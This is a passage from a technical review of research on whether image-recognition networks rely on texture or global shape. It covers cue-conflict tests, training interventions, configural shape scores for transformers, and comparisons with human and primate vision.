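The preference for texture may come from the training objective, from how researchers prepare the training pictures, or from convolution itself. Hermann and colleagues varied these factors separately.

### Learning shape when the labels require it

They first checked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. Using one set of pictures in which shape and texture conflict, they trained some copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name the shape and others to name the texture. The clearest comparison came from Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter, such as an H made of Ts. The large and small letters come from the same alphabet and differ only in size, so neither task is harder in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately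 as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer pictures and less training to learn the large letter than the small ones.

Convolution therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning large shapes. But a few long strokes may be enough to identify a letter, so this isn't evidence that the networks would learn how an animal's parts are arranged.

### Cropping and altering the training pictures

In standard ImageNet training, the network is trained on random crops of each photograph, enlarged to full size. A crop can cover as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop of the retriever might show only its flank, but the label is still "golden retriever". Hermann and colleagues suspected that this makes shape an unreliable cue but keeps fur a reliable one. When they trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shape bias also rose in the three other networks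 they tried. But ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They also altered the colours of half the training pictures at random, blurred them and added noise. The table shows how ResNet-50 changed as they combined these measures. The middle columns give percentages of the 1,200 cue-conflict pictures.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
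|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| Crops covering at least 64% of the picture | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| More frequent changes, longer training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The score rose both because shape answers more than tripled and because texture answers fell. The final network also recognised more hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes, with 30.5% correct compared with 22.4% for the standard network.

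Hermann and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. But the underlying photographs were the same in every row, and only the way the training procedure presented them changed, so the effects of the data and the training procedure are hard to separate here.

### Training objectives and architecture

ImageNet's labels could encourage networks to use texture, since telling apart 120 breeds of dog requires attention to their coats. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that don't use class labels, froze the convolutional layers, and then trained the final layers to classify ImageNet images.

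Training ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees) gave it a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for training with labels. But the share of shape answers hardly changed, rising from 13.5% to 14.2%, while texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The network had mostly become worse at using texture. Another task, recognising altered copies of the same picture, lowered shape bias to 14.4%.

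SimCLR, a method that also learns by matching altered copies of a picture, reached 37.0%. A network trained with labels on pictures altered in the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably mattered more than the training objective. More recently, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reported that networks trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape on a conflict test made from TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures.

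Architecture also had some effect. AlexNet gave more shape answers than ResNet-50 under most objectives. Three versions of CORnet, which is designed to imitate the primate visual system, had shape biases of 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, so this design did not reliably increase shape bias. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local self-attention left its shape bias about the same (20.2% with attention, 23.2% with convolution). This is fairly direct evidence against convolution being the cause of the preference for texture, although the attention covered only small neighbourhoods.

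### Shape that the output does not use

A network's label can follow texture even when its inner layers contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet, then trained linear classifiers on the layers' outputs to identify either the shape or the texture category of cue-conflict pictures. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Using the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the classifiers identified 77.9% of the shapes and 65.6% of the textures correctly. Using that of ResNet-50, they identified 66.2% of the shapes and 80.9% of the textures.

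Accuracy for shape fell after ResNet-50's average pooling and in AlexNet's final layers, so some shape information is lost late in the network, and the output makes little use of what remains. However, a classifier that decodes "cat" correctly may be relying on an encoded ear rather than an encoded arrangement of parts.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) found something similar using a different method in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They froze all the filters in a network trained on ordinary photographs. They then used stylised pictures to retrain only the two numbers that scale and shift each feature map in the normalisation layers. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400 cue-conflict pictures. The network could already detect features that help to identify shape, but it had given them little weight.

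### Signal and noise

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) propose that training favours texture because of signal strength and noise, which are properties of any visual feature. They made artificial pictures from ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class had two features, such as a plus sign and a banded patch, and either was enough to identify it. After training a ResNet-18 on five such classes, they showed it pictures that combined features from different classes and recorded which feature's class it chose.

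The network preferred features that covered more pixels. When Wolff and Wolff made the largest features small and the smallest ones large, the preferences reversed. With size held equal, they found no general preference for shape, texture or colour. Three changes made a feature less preferred: varying its appearance within a class, making it resemble a feature of another class, and leaving it out of some of the class's training pictures. They summarise this as

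preference = signal − noise

where signal is the number of pixels and noise combines the three kinds of unreliability. This is a rule of thumb more than a formula, because it doesn't specify units or how much each kind of noise counts.

The rule suggests why texture would work well as a cue on ImageNet. A dog's coat covers much of its body and looks similar in most poses, while its outline changes whenever it sits or turns its head. Leg count would be a particularly poor cue because it doesn't distinguish breeds and some legs are often hidden. These applications of the rule are reasonable, but Wolff and Wolff tested it only on simple artificial features.

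The rule also predicts that changing the test pictures could reverse a network's preference without retraining. Wolff and Wolff tested this on the original cue-conflict pictures with an ordinary ResNet-50. When they painted the background white, leaving texture only on the object, shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. Shrinking the masked objects to half size raised it to 87.7%, as expected if texture depends on an object's area and shape on the length of its edges.

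Based on the reported figures, the share of all pictures that the network labelled by shape rose from about 14% to 44% with the white background. This effect is stronger than the original stencil pictures suggested, because networks still leaned towards texture in those pictures despite the plain background. Wolff and Wolff point out that stencils remove the contours inside an object, while style transfer keeps many of them. A white background also adds a sharp outline, so masking the background both strengthens shape and weakens texture. For this ResNet-50, at least, texture answers outnumbered shape answers only when the background was textured.

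### Training on stylised pictures

The best-known attempt to change the preference for texture is Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Brushstrokes replaced a retriever's fur, for example. Because the style was unrelated to the label, it didn't help a classifier predict the label.

They used a faster form of style transfer than the one that made the test pictures. It runs the photograph through a network and changes the average and spread of each feature map to match the painting's:

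new value = s_painting × (old value − m_photo) / s_photo + m_painting

Here m is a map's average and s is its standard deviation. A value one standard deviation above the photograph's average ends up one standard deviation above the painting's. The contours stay roughly in place, while colours and fine detail change.

ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% after training on these pictures alone, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of picture together gave an accuracy of 74.6%. Further training on photographs raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the ordinary network's.

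Geirhos and colleagues also used BagNets to check that small patches were not enough to classify stylised pictures. With 9-pixel patches, a BagNet had the right label among its first five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary photographs but only 10.0% of stylised ones. With 33-pixel patches the figures were 86.4% and 48.9%, and an unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%. They concluded that stylised pictures force a network to combine information over long distances. The results do show that it needs an area wider than 33 pixels, but that area could still contain just an ear or muzzle rather than the whole animal.

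### Keeping only the strongest responses

In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) changed the network instead of the pictures. They started from the finding that only about 4 to 6 of every 1,000 neurons in part of a macaque's visual cortex respond strongly to any one natural picture. To imitate this, they added a step that keeps only the largest values in each feature map and sets the rest to zero. If a map has 100 positions and the setting is 20%, the step keeps the 20 largest values.

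Adding this step to AlexNet or VGG-16 after training raised their shape bias considerably. When the step kept 10% or 20% of responses, their shape bias matched or exceeded that of the best vision transformers in the comparison. The effect varied widely between categories. The group also generated textures from VGG-16's Gram matrices with and without the strongest responses. The pictures lost much of their structure without the strongest responses, which suggests that weak responses mainly carry texture.

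They then trained ResNet-18 with the step in place, on two sets of ten ImageNet classes chosen for their distinctive shapes. On the first set, accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.4% on ordinary pictures and from 49.3% to 55.4% on stylised ones. On the second, it rose from 81.3% to 83.4% and from 52.4% to 59.7%. The sets were small, however, and picking classes with distinctive shapes may have favoured the method.

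During training, the surviving responses tended to form connected regions that matched parts of objects. Li and colleagues say the percentage kept effectively sets the size of these parts. This is evidence that the network detects parts more cleanly, but not that it uses their arrangement.

### A training schedule based on infant vision

Babies see a blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless world at first. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that imitate how sight develops from birth to age 25. They drew on measurements from decades of research on human vision, and each pass through the training pictures represented one to four months of life.

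Blur decreased with age, and colour gradually replaced grey. To imitate poor sensitivity to contrast, the group split each picture into waves of different widths and deleted the weak ones. In the early part of the schedule, they deleted any wave with power below

T = P_max × β × (1 − C)

where P_max is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 for a newborn to 1 for an adult, and β sets how severe the loss is at birth. If β were 0.0001, a simulated newborn would lose every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. At half of adult sensitivity, the threshold would be half as high. Later in the schedule, it was also divided by a number that grew with age.

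Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, which has 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the schedule raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A second raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and a third raised shape bias to 90%. They had chosen these versions from a range of settings, partly by their shape bias on a smaller collection. They then used the same settings on ecoset and ImageNet, and with eight other architectures, and shape bias rose each time.

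Contrast mattered most. Imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for imitating only blur. Shuffling the stages in time produced fewer shape answers. This suggests that the schedule does more than add varied pictures, although shuffling may have harmed learning by mixing severely degraded pictures into the final stages.

### Does more shape bias make networks more robust?

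Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2019 that a network that follows shape should cope better with noise, snow and poor image quality, because these disturb fine texture more than large contours. They found that training on photographs and stylised pictures together lowered the error score on ImageNet-C, a test with 15 kinds of corruption, from 76.7 to 69.3. This score measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's. The same training, followed by further training on photographs, also raised the score for locating objects on PASCAL VOC from 70.7 to 75.1.

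But the network trained only on stylised pictures, which had a shape bias of 81%, scored 77.3 on ImageNet-C, slightly worse than the ordinary network. It did better on noise but much worse on two of the four kinds of blur. Its lower accuracy on clean photographs explains part of this, but the result doesn't fit a simple link between shape bias and robustness.

Mummadi and colleagues separated the two by training networks on edge drawings of 20 ImageNet classes, which keep contours but have no texture or painted style. After further training that included ordinary photographs, all the networks scored about 87% on clean pictures. The shape-bias values in the table come from applying the usual formula to their counts from 100 cue-conflict pictures.

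| First trained on | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94 | 77.6 |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Photographs blended with stylised edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 63 | 79.0 |

Mummadi and colleagues say that training on edge drawings gave a stronger shape bias than training on stylised photographs. It did produce more shape answers, but the usual ratio was lower. Their main argument holds either way, because training on edge drawings greatly increased shape bias over ordinary training but slightly reduced robustness, and the most robust network had only a moderate shape bias.

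They conclude that stylising works as strong data augmentation, which shows the network many varied versions of the same pictures. The higher shape bias is mostly a by-product. Borrowing styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as borrowing them from paintings, which fits this explanation.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a link between shape bias and robustness across 48 networks. All were ResNet-50s, so architectural differences could not affect the comparison. These five networks show that shape bias and robustness are only loosely related.

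| Training method | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21 | 76.2 | 41.1 |
| Stylised pictures only | 81 | 60.2 | 39.8 |
| Strong adversarial training | 72 | 54.5 | 28.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix (heavy image alterations) | 52 | 75.8 | 59.5 |
| Modern torchvision recipe | 17 | 80.3 | 50.0 |

The modern recipe produced a lower shape bias than the original training, but much higher accuracy on corrupted pictures. Across all 48 networks, shape bias fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. Hermann and colleagues had found the opposite across 16 architectures, but the findings are compatible. Better architectures may pick up more of every cue, including shape, whereas changing the training of one architecture to favour shape often makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs.

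Among networks without adversarial training, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate link between shape bias and accuracy on sketches, cartoons and other unusual depictions. That makes sense, because such pictures lack the usual textures. Their results are correlations, so they can't rule out that shape bias helps in some circumstances, but they do show that a network's shape bias is a poor guide to its robustness in general.

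Even so, *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) and *ODF-Net* (2026) both cite the 2019 results as evidence that shape bias and robustness improve together. The infant-vision networks offer newer support, since they were about twice as accurate as ordinary networks on severely noisy, blurred or weather-affected pictures. But they had trained on blurred and degraded pictures, so familiarity could explain some of their higher accuracy. Contrast training alone helped with most corruptions and raised shape bias the most, which is consistent with either shape bias or familiarity as the explanation.

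Two other recent findings suggest that the ability to use shape matters more than a preference for it. Kim and colleagues scored the use of shape and texture separately and found that more accurate networks used both cues more. Doshi and colleagues report that networks better at identifying both pictures in their rearranged pairs also tended to be more robust to noise. However, the 86 models they compared differ in architecture and training, a weakness that Gavrikov and Keuper tried to avoid.

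### Preference and global structure

Most of these methods clearly moved the preference towards shape, but the usual test doesn't distinguish between using the shape of a cat's ear and using the shape of the whole cat. The clearest example is the network trained on stylised pictures, which recognised Frankenstein animals just as well as intact ones in the silhouette experiments. Retraining it on circles and squares also revealed no use of global shape.

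Mummadi and colleagues have some evidence that training can increase reliance on arrangement. They took photographs that all the networks had classified correctly, cut each into four large squares and shuffled the squares. A network trained on photographs with randomised styles got 79% of the shuffled images right, compared with 67% for one trained on stylised edge drawings. The network trained on edge drawings may have depended more on how the large pieces fit together, but the seams between the squares could also be especially disruptive to a network that learned from edges.

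The infant-vision schedule has the best evidence of a real improvement. Lu and colleagues tested their networks on IllusionBench, whose images arrange the elements of a scene into a large hidden shape. Identifying the shape requires combining features from across the image. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7% of the shapes, one trained on stylised pictures identified 14.3%, and the strongest version of the infant-vision network identified 36.2%. That network was also much less likely to identify the scene instead of the shape.

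This network evidently uses large-scale form better than the others, though it still missed most of the shapes. It may have learned coarser filters from the blurred pictures used early in its training, which would help it find a large outline but not the separate parts inside it. None of these studies varied how many parts an animal had, so it is unknown whether any of the methods would make a network more sensitive to two extra legs.

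## Global structure in transformers and vision-language models

Most of the networks described so far are convolutional. Self-attention gives a vision transformer a more direct way to relate distant parts of an animal, but the transformer may not use it. The transformers in the Frankenstein experiments labelled the altered silhouettes as accurately as the intact ones. More recent tests suggest that some transformers do use the arrangement of parts, and that whether they do depends largely on their training.

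### Two animals from the same sixteen squares

The wolf and the elephant mentioned at the start belong to a set of 72 pairs. Doshi and colleagues made them with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step the generator estimated the noise twice, once with the squares in the wolf order and once in the elephant order. The program then put the second estimate back into the wolf order and combined it with the first. Over many steps, this produced squares that form a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

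The pictures show nine kinds of animal (bear, rabbit, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf) in black paint on a grey background. The measure is the Configural Shape Score:

CSS = pairs with both pictures labelled correctly / all pairs

Someone guessing among nine animals would get both right in one pair out of 81, or about 1.2% of the time. A classifier that scored each square separately and added up the scores could never get both right, because it would give the wolf and the elephant the same label. Unlike shape bias, the score doesn't rise just because a network gets worse at using texture.

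The group compared only the ImageNet labels that belong to the nine animals, using the highest logit for each animal. A network could therefore be marked correct for "wolf" even if a label outside the nine animals had the highest logit of all 1,000.

The two pictures in a pair don't match perfectly. The group cropped them from 256 to 224 pixels wide before testing, so a square at the edge of the wolf loses a strip that it may keep in the elephant. The joins between squares are a bigger worry, because a network might succeed by recognising a head that spans two neighbouring squares, without relating it to the rest of the body. The near-chance results of BagNets suggest that small features at the joins are not enough. The three versions got only one, two and four of the 72 pairs right, while labelling between 41% and 61% of ImageNet photographs correctly. But even the largest BagNet patch,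 at 33 pixels, is only about half as wide as a square, so a network with larger receptive fields might still be able to use the joins.

### Scores across 86 models

The table gives the scores that the group reports for individual models, with the number of pairs that each percentage implies.

| Model | Training | Pairs right, of 72 | CSS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | Class labels | 4 | 5.5 |
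| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 12 | 16.67 |
| Vision transformer B/16 | Class labels | 17 | 23.61 |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | No labels | 44 | 61.11 |
| SigLIP B/16 (transformer) | Pictures with text | 56 | 77.78 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (transformer) | Pictures with text | 56 | 77.78 |

The group also tested people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then half a second of visual noise, and then clicked one of nine icons. The best models came close to the human score.

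SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, like CLIP, learn to match pictures with text. DINOv2 learns without labels, largely by producing similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. Doshi and colleagues suggest that such training objectives, which reward consistency across the whole picture, are unusually good at teaching a model about whole shapes.

That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the objective, because the top models also learned from far more pictures than ImageNet contains. The 86 models included ResNet-50s trained on about a billion pictures, and these were not among the leaders, so a large collection is not enough for a convolutional network. It could still matter a great deal for a transformer. Someone would have to train the same transformer on the same pictures with different objectives to separate the two explanations.

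The style of the pictures could also matter. Captioned pictures from the web include many paintings and drawings, while ImageNet is mostly photographs. A network that has trouble with any painted wolf will get a low score even if it can use arrangement. However, networks trained on stylised ImageNet, in which every picture looks painted, scored little or no higher than ordinary networks, which counts against this explanation.

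The same result shows how far the score differs from shape bias. Training on stylised pictures, adversarial training and keeping only the strongest responses all raised shape bias substantially, but they hardly changed CSS. Across all the models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. (The group used a version of shape bias that adjusts for how many shapes a network gets right.)

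CSS also predicted performance on other tests better than shape bias did. Its correlation with reliance on the object rather than the background, measured with ImageNet-9, was 0.76, compared with 0.32 for shape bias. For robustness to noise, the correlations were 0.81 for CSS and 0.62 for shape bias.

Doshi and colleagues repeated the cue-conflict test with the texture removed from the background, as Wolff and Wolff had done with one ResNet-50. Shape bias rose consistently across the 86 models. Removing the background texture raised shape bias in ordinary networks about as much as retraining on stylised pictures had raised it in others.

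### Blocking attention between distant patches

A transformer can relate distant parts of an animal only through attention, so blocking attention should lower the score of a model that does this. Doshi and colleagues tested this on DINOv2-B/14, which divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. They changed the attention in one chosen layer at a time, without retraining the model.

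In one condition, each patch could exchange information only with patches up to one or two steps away, and in the other, only with patches farther away. The class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information for the final label, kept access to every patch in both conditions.

Letting patches attend only to their neighbours in the middle layers changed the class token a lot and sharply lowered CSS, but the same restriction had much less effect in early and late layers. Letting patches attend only to distant patches made little difference. The group interprets this to mean that early layers describe each patch locally, middle layers revise these descriptions using the rest of the picture, and late layers collect the results.

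"Distant" patches can still be fairly close here. Two steps in each direction cover five patches, or 70 pixels, slightly more than the width of one puzzle square. The experiment therefore shows that the model needs information from beyond roughly one square, but not that it has to relate the head to the tail.

The group concluded that these longer connections are both necessary and sufficient. The results fit the claim that they are necessary well, but it is harder to accept that they are sufficient, because neighbouring patches could still exchange information in all the layers the group had left unchanged.

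The transformer trained on class labels depended less on distant patches. That could be partly because it got only 17 pairs right to begin with, so its score had less room to fall. But its class token also changed less, and that measure isn't limited by the low starting score.

### From shared pieces to shared categories

Convolutional networks have no attention to block, so the group also compared the models' internal numbers for three kinds of picture pair:

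- the same squares arranged as different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant
- different squares showing different animals
- different squares showing the same animal, such as two wolves

Suppose that, in some layer, the wolf and elephant made from the same squares have a similarity of 0.8, while a wolf and an elephant made from different squares have a similarity of 0.5. Sharing squares then raises the similarity by 0.3. If two wolves made from different squares have a similarity of 0.6, sharing a category raises it by only 0.1, so this layer would mainly encode the squares.

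ResNet-50 behaved like this at every layer, including the last. In EVA-CLIP, shared squares also mattered most in the early layers, but the category began to matter just past the midpoint. By the final layers, pictures of the same animal were the most similar, and sharing squares made no difference.

Across all the models, a higher CSS correlated with a stronger influence of the category in the last layer (0.80) and a weaker influence of the pieces (−0.70). Some relationship of this kind is almost guaranteed, because a model that labels both animals correctly must end up with different numbers for them. The location of the change within the network is more useful, and it agrees with the attention experiment.

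In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how the successful models do this. They developed a method for separating a model's internal numbers into the position of each patch and what the patch depicts. In models with high scores, the layout of positions stayed intact into the deeper layers, while attention added information from the rest of the picture to the description of each patch. That description might change from a dark curve to a wolf's ear, while the patch's position stayed at the upper left. When the researchers removed this added context from the middle layers, CSS collapsed.

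The follow-up describes convolutional networks and transformers trained on class labels as failing the test. That slightly understates the performance of ResNet-50, which got 12 pairs right when guessing would give about one. It evidently makes some use of arrangement over distances larger than a BagNet's patches.

A model that represents positions and parts has much of what it would need to detect an extra leg. The anagrams can't show whether it detects one, because a model can distinguish a wolf from an elephant without checking that either has four legs.

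### Shape bias in very large models

On the original cue-conflict test, some large transformers come much closer to human shape bias than ResNet-50 did. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a shape bias of 87% for a model of that size. People scored 95.9%. The model had learned from billions of pictures, so its score could reflect the data, the architecture or the number of weights.

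The shape bias of a vision-language model also depends on the prompt. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, found that these models often had a higher shape bias than their image encoders alone. They could move shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt. None of the models they tested reached the human score.

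A prompt doesn't change any weights, so the image encoder must already have been passing on information about both cues. The prompt changed which cue the model favoured, not its ability to use either one. A single shape-bias figure for a vision-language model is therefore hard to interpret without the exact wording of the prompt.

A high score on this test does not guarantee that a model handles exact spatial relations well. According to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), vision-language models were good at matching two sketchy drawings of spoons but poor at judging whether the gaps in two circles were in the same place. A model can match the spoons by recognising both as spoons, but a circle is in the same category wherever its gap is, so the model has to compare positions. Recognising the familiar category also did not help models answer the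 question in the leg-counting failures of 2025. Both results concern particular generations of models, and newer ones may do better.

### Silhouettes, fur and rows of small objects

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University reported a much less favourable comparison in *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods.

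Some of the altered pictures were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a surface pattern, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. A third kind was filled edge to edge with many small objects, which preserved interior details but destroyed the usual outline. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when recognition depended on the silhouette alone.

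So many different networks were tested that this result is unlikely to depend on one old design, as it might have with VGG-19. But Jarvers and Neumann's objection about unfamiliar pictures applies here too. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* mentions that AI sometimes took the altered pictures for crossword puzzles. "Crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so some of these mistakes may resemble the "envelope" answers that VGG-19 gave for line drawings. If so, they came from the picture's overall look, not from a failure to put parts together.

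The pictures full of small objects are also hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues would count such a picture as a texture, but if each small object is complete, its parts are still in the right places. A network that recognises the picture may therefore be using either surface detail or the shape of one small object.

The study's results may be compatible with the near-human scores on the anagrams, because the two tests differ. An anagram is full of painted detail and the model chooses among nine animals, whereas the silhouettes had no interior detail and came from 48 categories. A transformer could be good at relating an eye, a muzzle and a leg to one another and still have trouble when only the outline is left.

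The two groups also judge success differently. Doshi and colleagues measure how many pairs a model gets right, so a model can do well by any method that uses the arrangement. Kato and colleagues also looked at whether a network does well and badly on the same kinds of picture as people. A network could use global structure and still differ from people on this measure, for example because it recognises fur better than they do. The poor results on silhouettes bear more directly on shape. The obvious next step is to test the same models on both silhouettes and anagrams, to see whether those that use arrangement in one test also use it in the other.

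### Broken contours

Herzog and colleagues found an even larger gap between people and the 1,038 networks they tested on broken contours. Participants first saw a heavily fragmented black-and-white picture of an object. The picture then became less fragmented step by step until they could pick the right object from 12 choices. The fragments were either short line segments, which keep the contour's direction, or dots, which don't.

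Both people and networks named the original colour pictures perfectly, but some networks had trouble even with complete contours. Most networks were only slightly above chance (about 8% with 12 choices) at every level of fragmentation. Human accuracy rose from roughly 20% on the most fragmented pictures, where the gap between people and networks was modest, to roughly 80% on the least fragmented, where it was very large.

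People did better with line segments than with dots, and so did some of the networks. This suggests that those networks used the direction of the fragments to some extent. The researchers concluded that networks show human-like contour integration only at coarse scales, and that this seems unrelated to how good they are at recognising objects in general.

That last finding agrees with the anagram study. Neither kind of success comes automatically with better classification of photographs.

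The results are harder to reconcile on how close the best models come to human performance. Some models come close on anagrams, but all 1,038 networks tested on fragments were far behind. One possible reason is the choice of models. Transformers did best on the anagrams, while the title of the fragment study, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, refers only to convolutional networks. Another possible reason is that the tasks require different abilities. A viewer has to join the fragments into a contour before using it to identify a shovel, whereas an anagram's parts are already complete. A model might be able to relate complete parts but unable to build them from fragments.

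Doshi had already trained feed-forward networks to join contours, so the failure on fragments is not a fixed limit of such networks. The ability rarely appeared in the 1,038 networks, which were not trained for it.

Herzog and colleagues also conclude that if networks can recognise objects in colour photographs without joining contours, then object recognition doesn't require it, and people may depend on contours less than is usually assumed. Someone who can name a line drawing of a banana doesn't necessarily use the same process to recognise a photograph of one.

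### Do networks and brains share a bias for texture?

Neuroscientists use networks as models of the visual system, partly because a network's internal numbers can predict the brain's responses to pictures. Several studies suggest that a network can predict these responses well without representing whole objects as people do.

In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tried to predict people's brain responses to pictures of objects from networks' internal numbers. They recorded the responses with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They then gave the networks synthesised textures instead, which keep the local statistics of a picture but not its global form. The internal numbers for the textures predicted the brain's responses to the original pictures just as well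 as the numbers for the originals did.

The predictions therefore didn't require an intact object as input. Loke and colleagues conclude that networks predict brain activity because the human visual cortex shares their bias for texture. The experiment supports this for the part of the brain's response that the networks can predict. The rest could still contain information about global form, which a network that doesn't encode such information couldn't predict.

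*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports a similar bias in monkeys, based on recordings from inferior temporal cortex, a late stage in the brain's processing of objects. The researchers showed macaques new objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. In photographs, shape and texture usually go together, which makes their effects harder to separate.

*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* complicates this picture. It used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one that tends to produce textures and one that tends to produce whole objects. The results shifted gradually in favour of the object generator along the ventral pathway, the series of brain areas most involved in recognising objects. The researchers used the same optimisation settings throughout, and a generator that was simply easier to steer should have had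 the same advantage in every area. But the two generators also differ in architecture and training, so the shift can't be attributed with certainty to the difference between textures and objects.

These findings may be compatible, because a late visual area could respond more to objects than an early one does and still give texture more weight than people's answers would suggest. Some neurons in V4, an intermediate area, prefer natural shapes, although Wube, Majaj and Oleskiw (2026) note in *Natural shape features facilitate object representation in cortical area V4* that it has been unclear how populations of these neurons contribute to the perception of objects in natural scenes.

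If the visual cortex is biased towards texture, people's shape bias of 95.9% needs an explanation. The cortex may encode both cues, with later stages giving more weight to shape when a person has to name the object. Hermann and colleagues found something like the reverse in ResNet-50, whose inner layers contained much information about shape that its output hardly used. In both cases, measuring what a system encodes would be a poor guide to how it answers.

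Networks and people could represent textures differently even if they shared a bias for texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compared human perception of textures with Gram matrices, the kind of table used in style transfer, from a range of networks and found that the two were not well aligned.

Good predictions can also hide differences between networks. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used the models to design series of pictures meant to control the firing of neurons precisely, then showed the pictures to monkeys while recording from their neurons. The models performed differently on this harder test.
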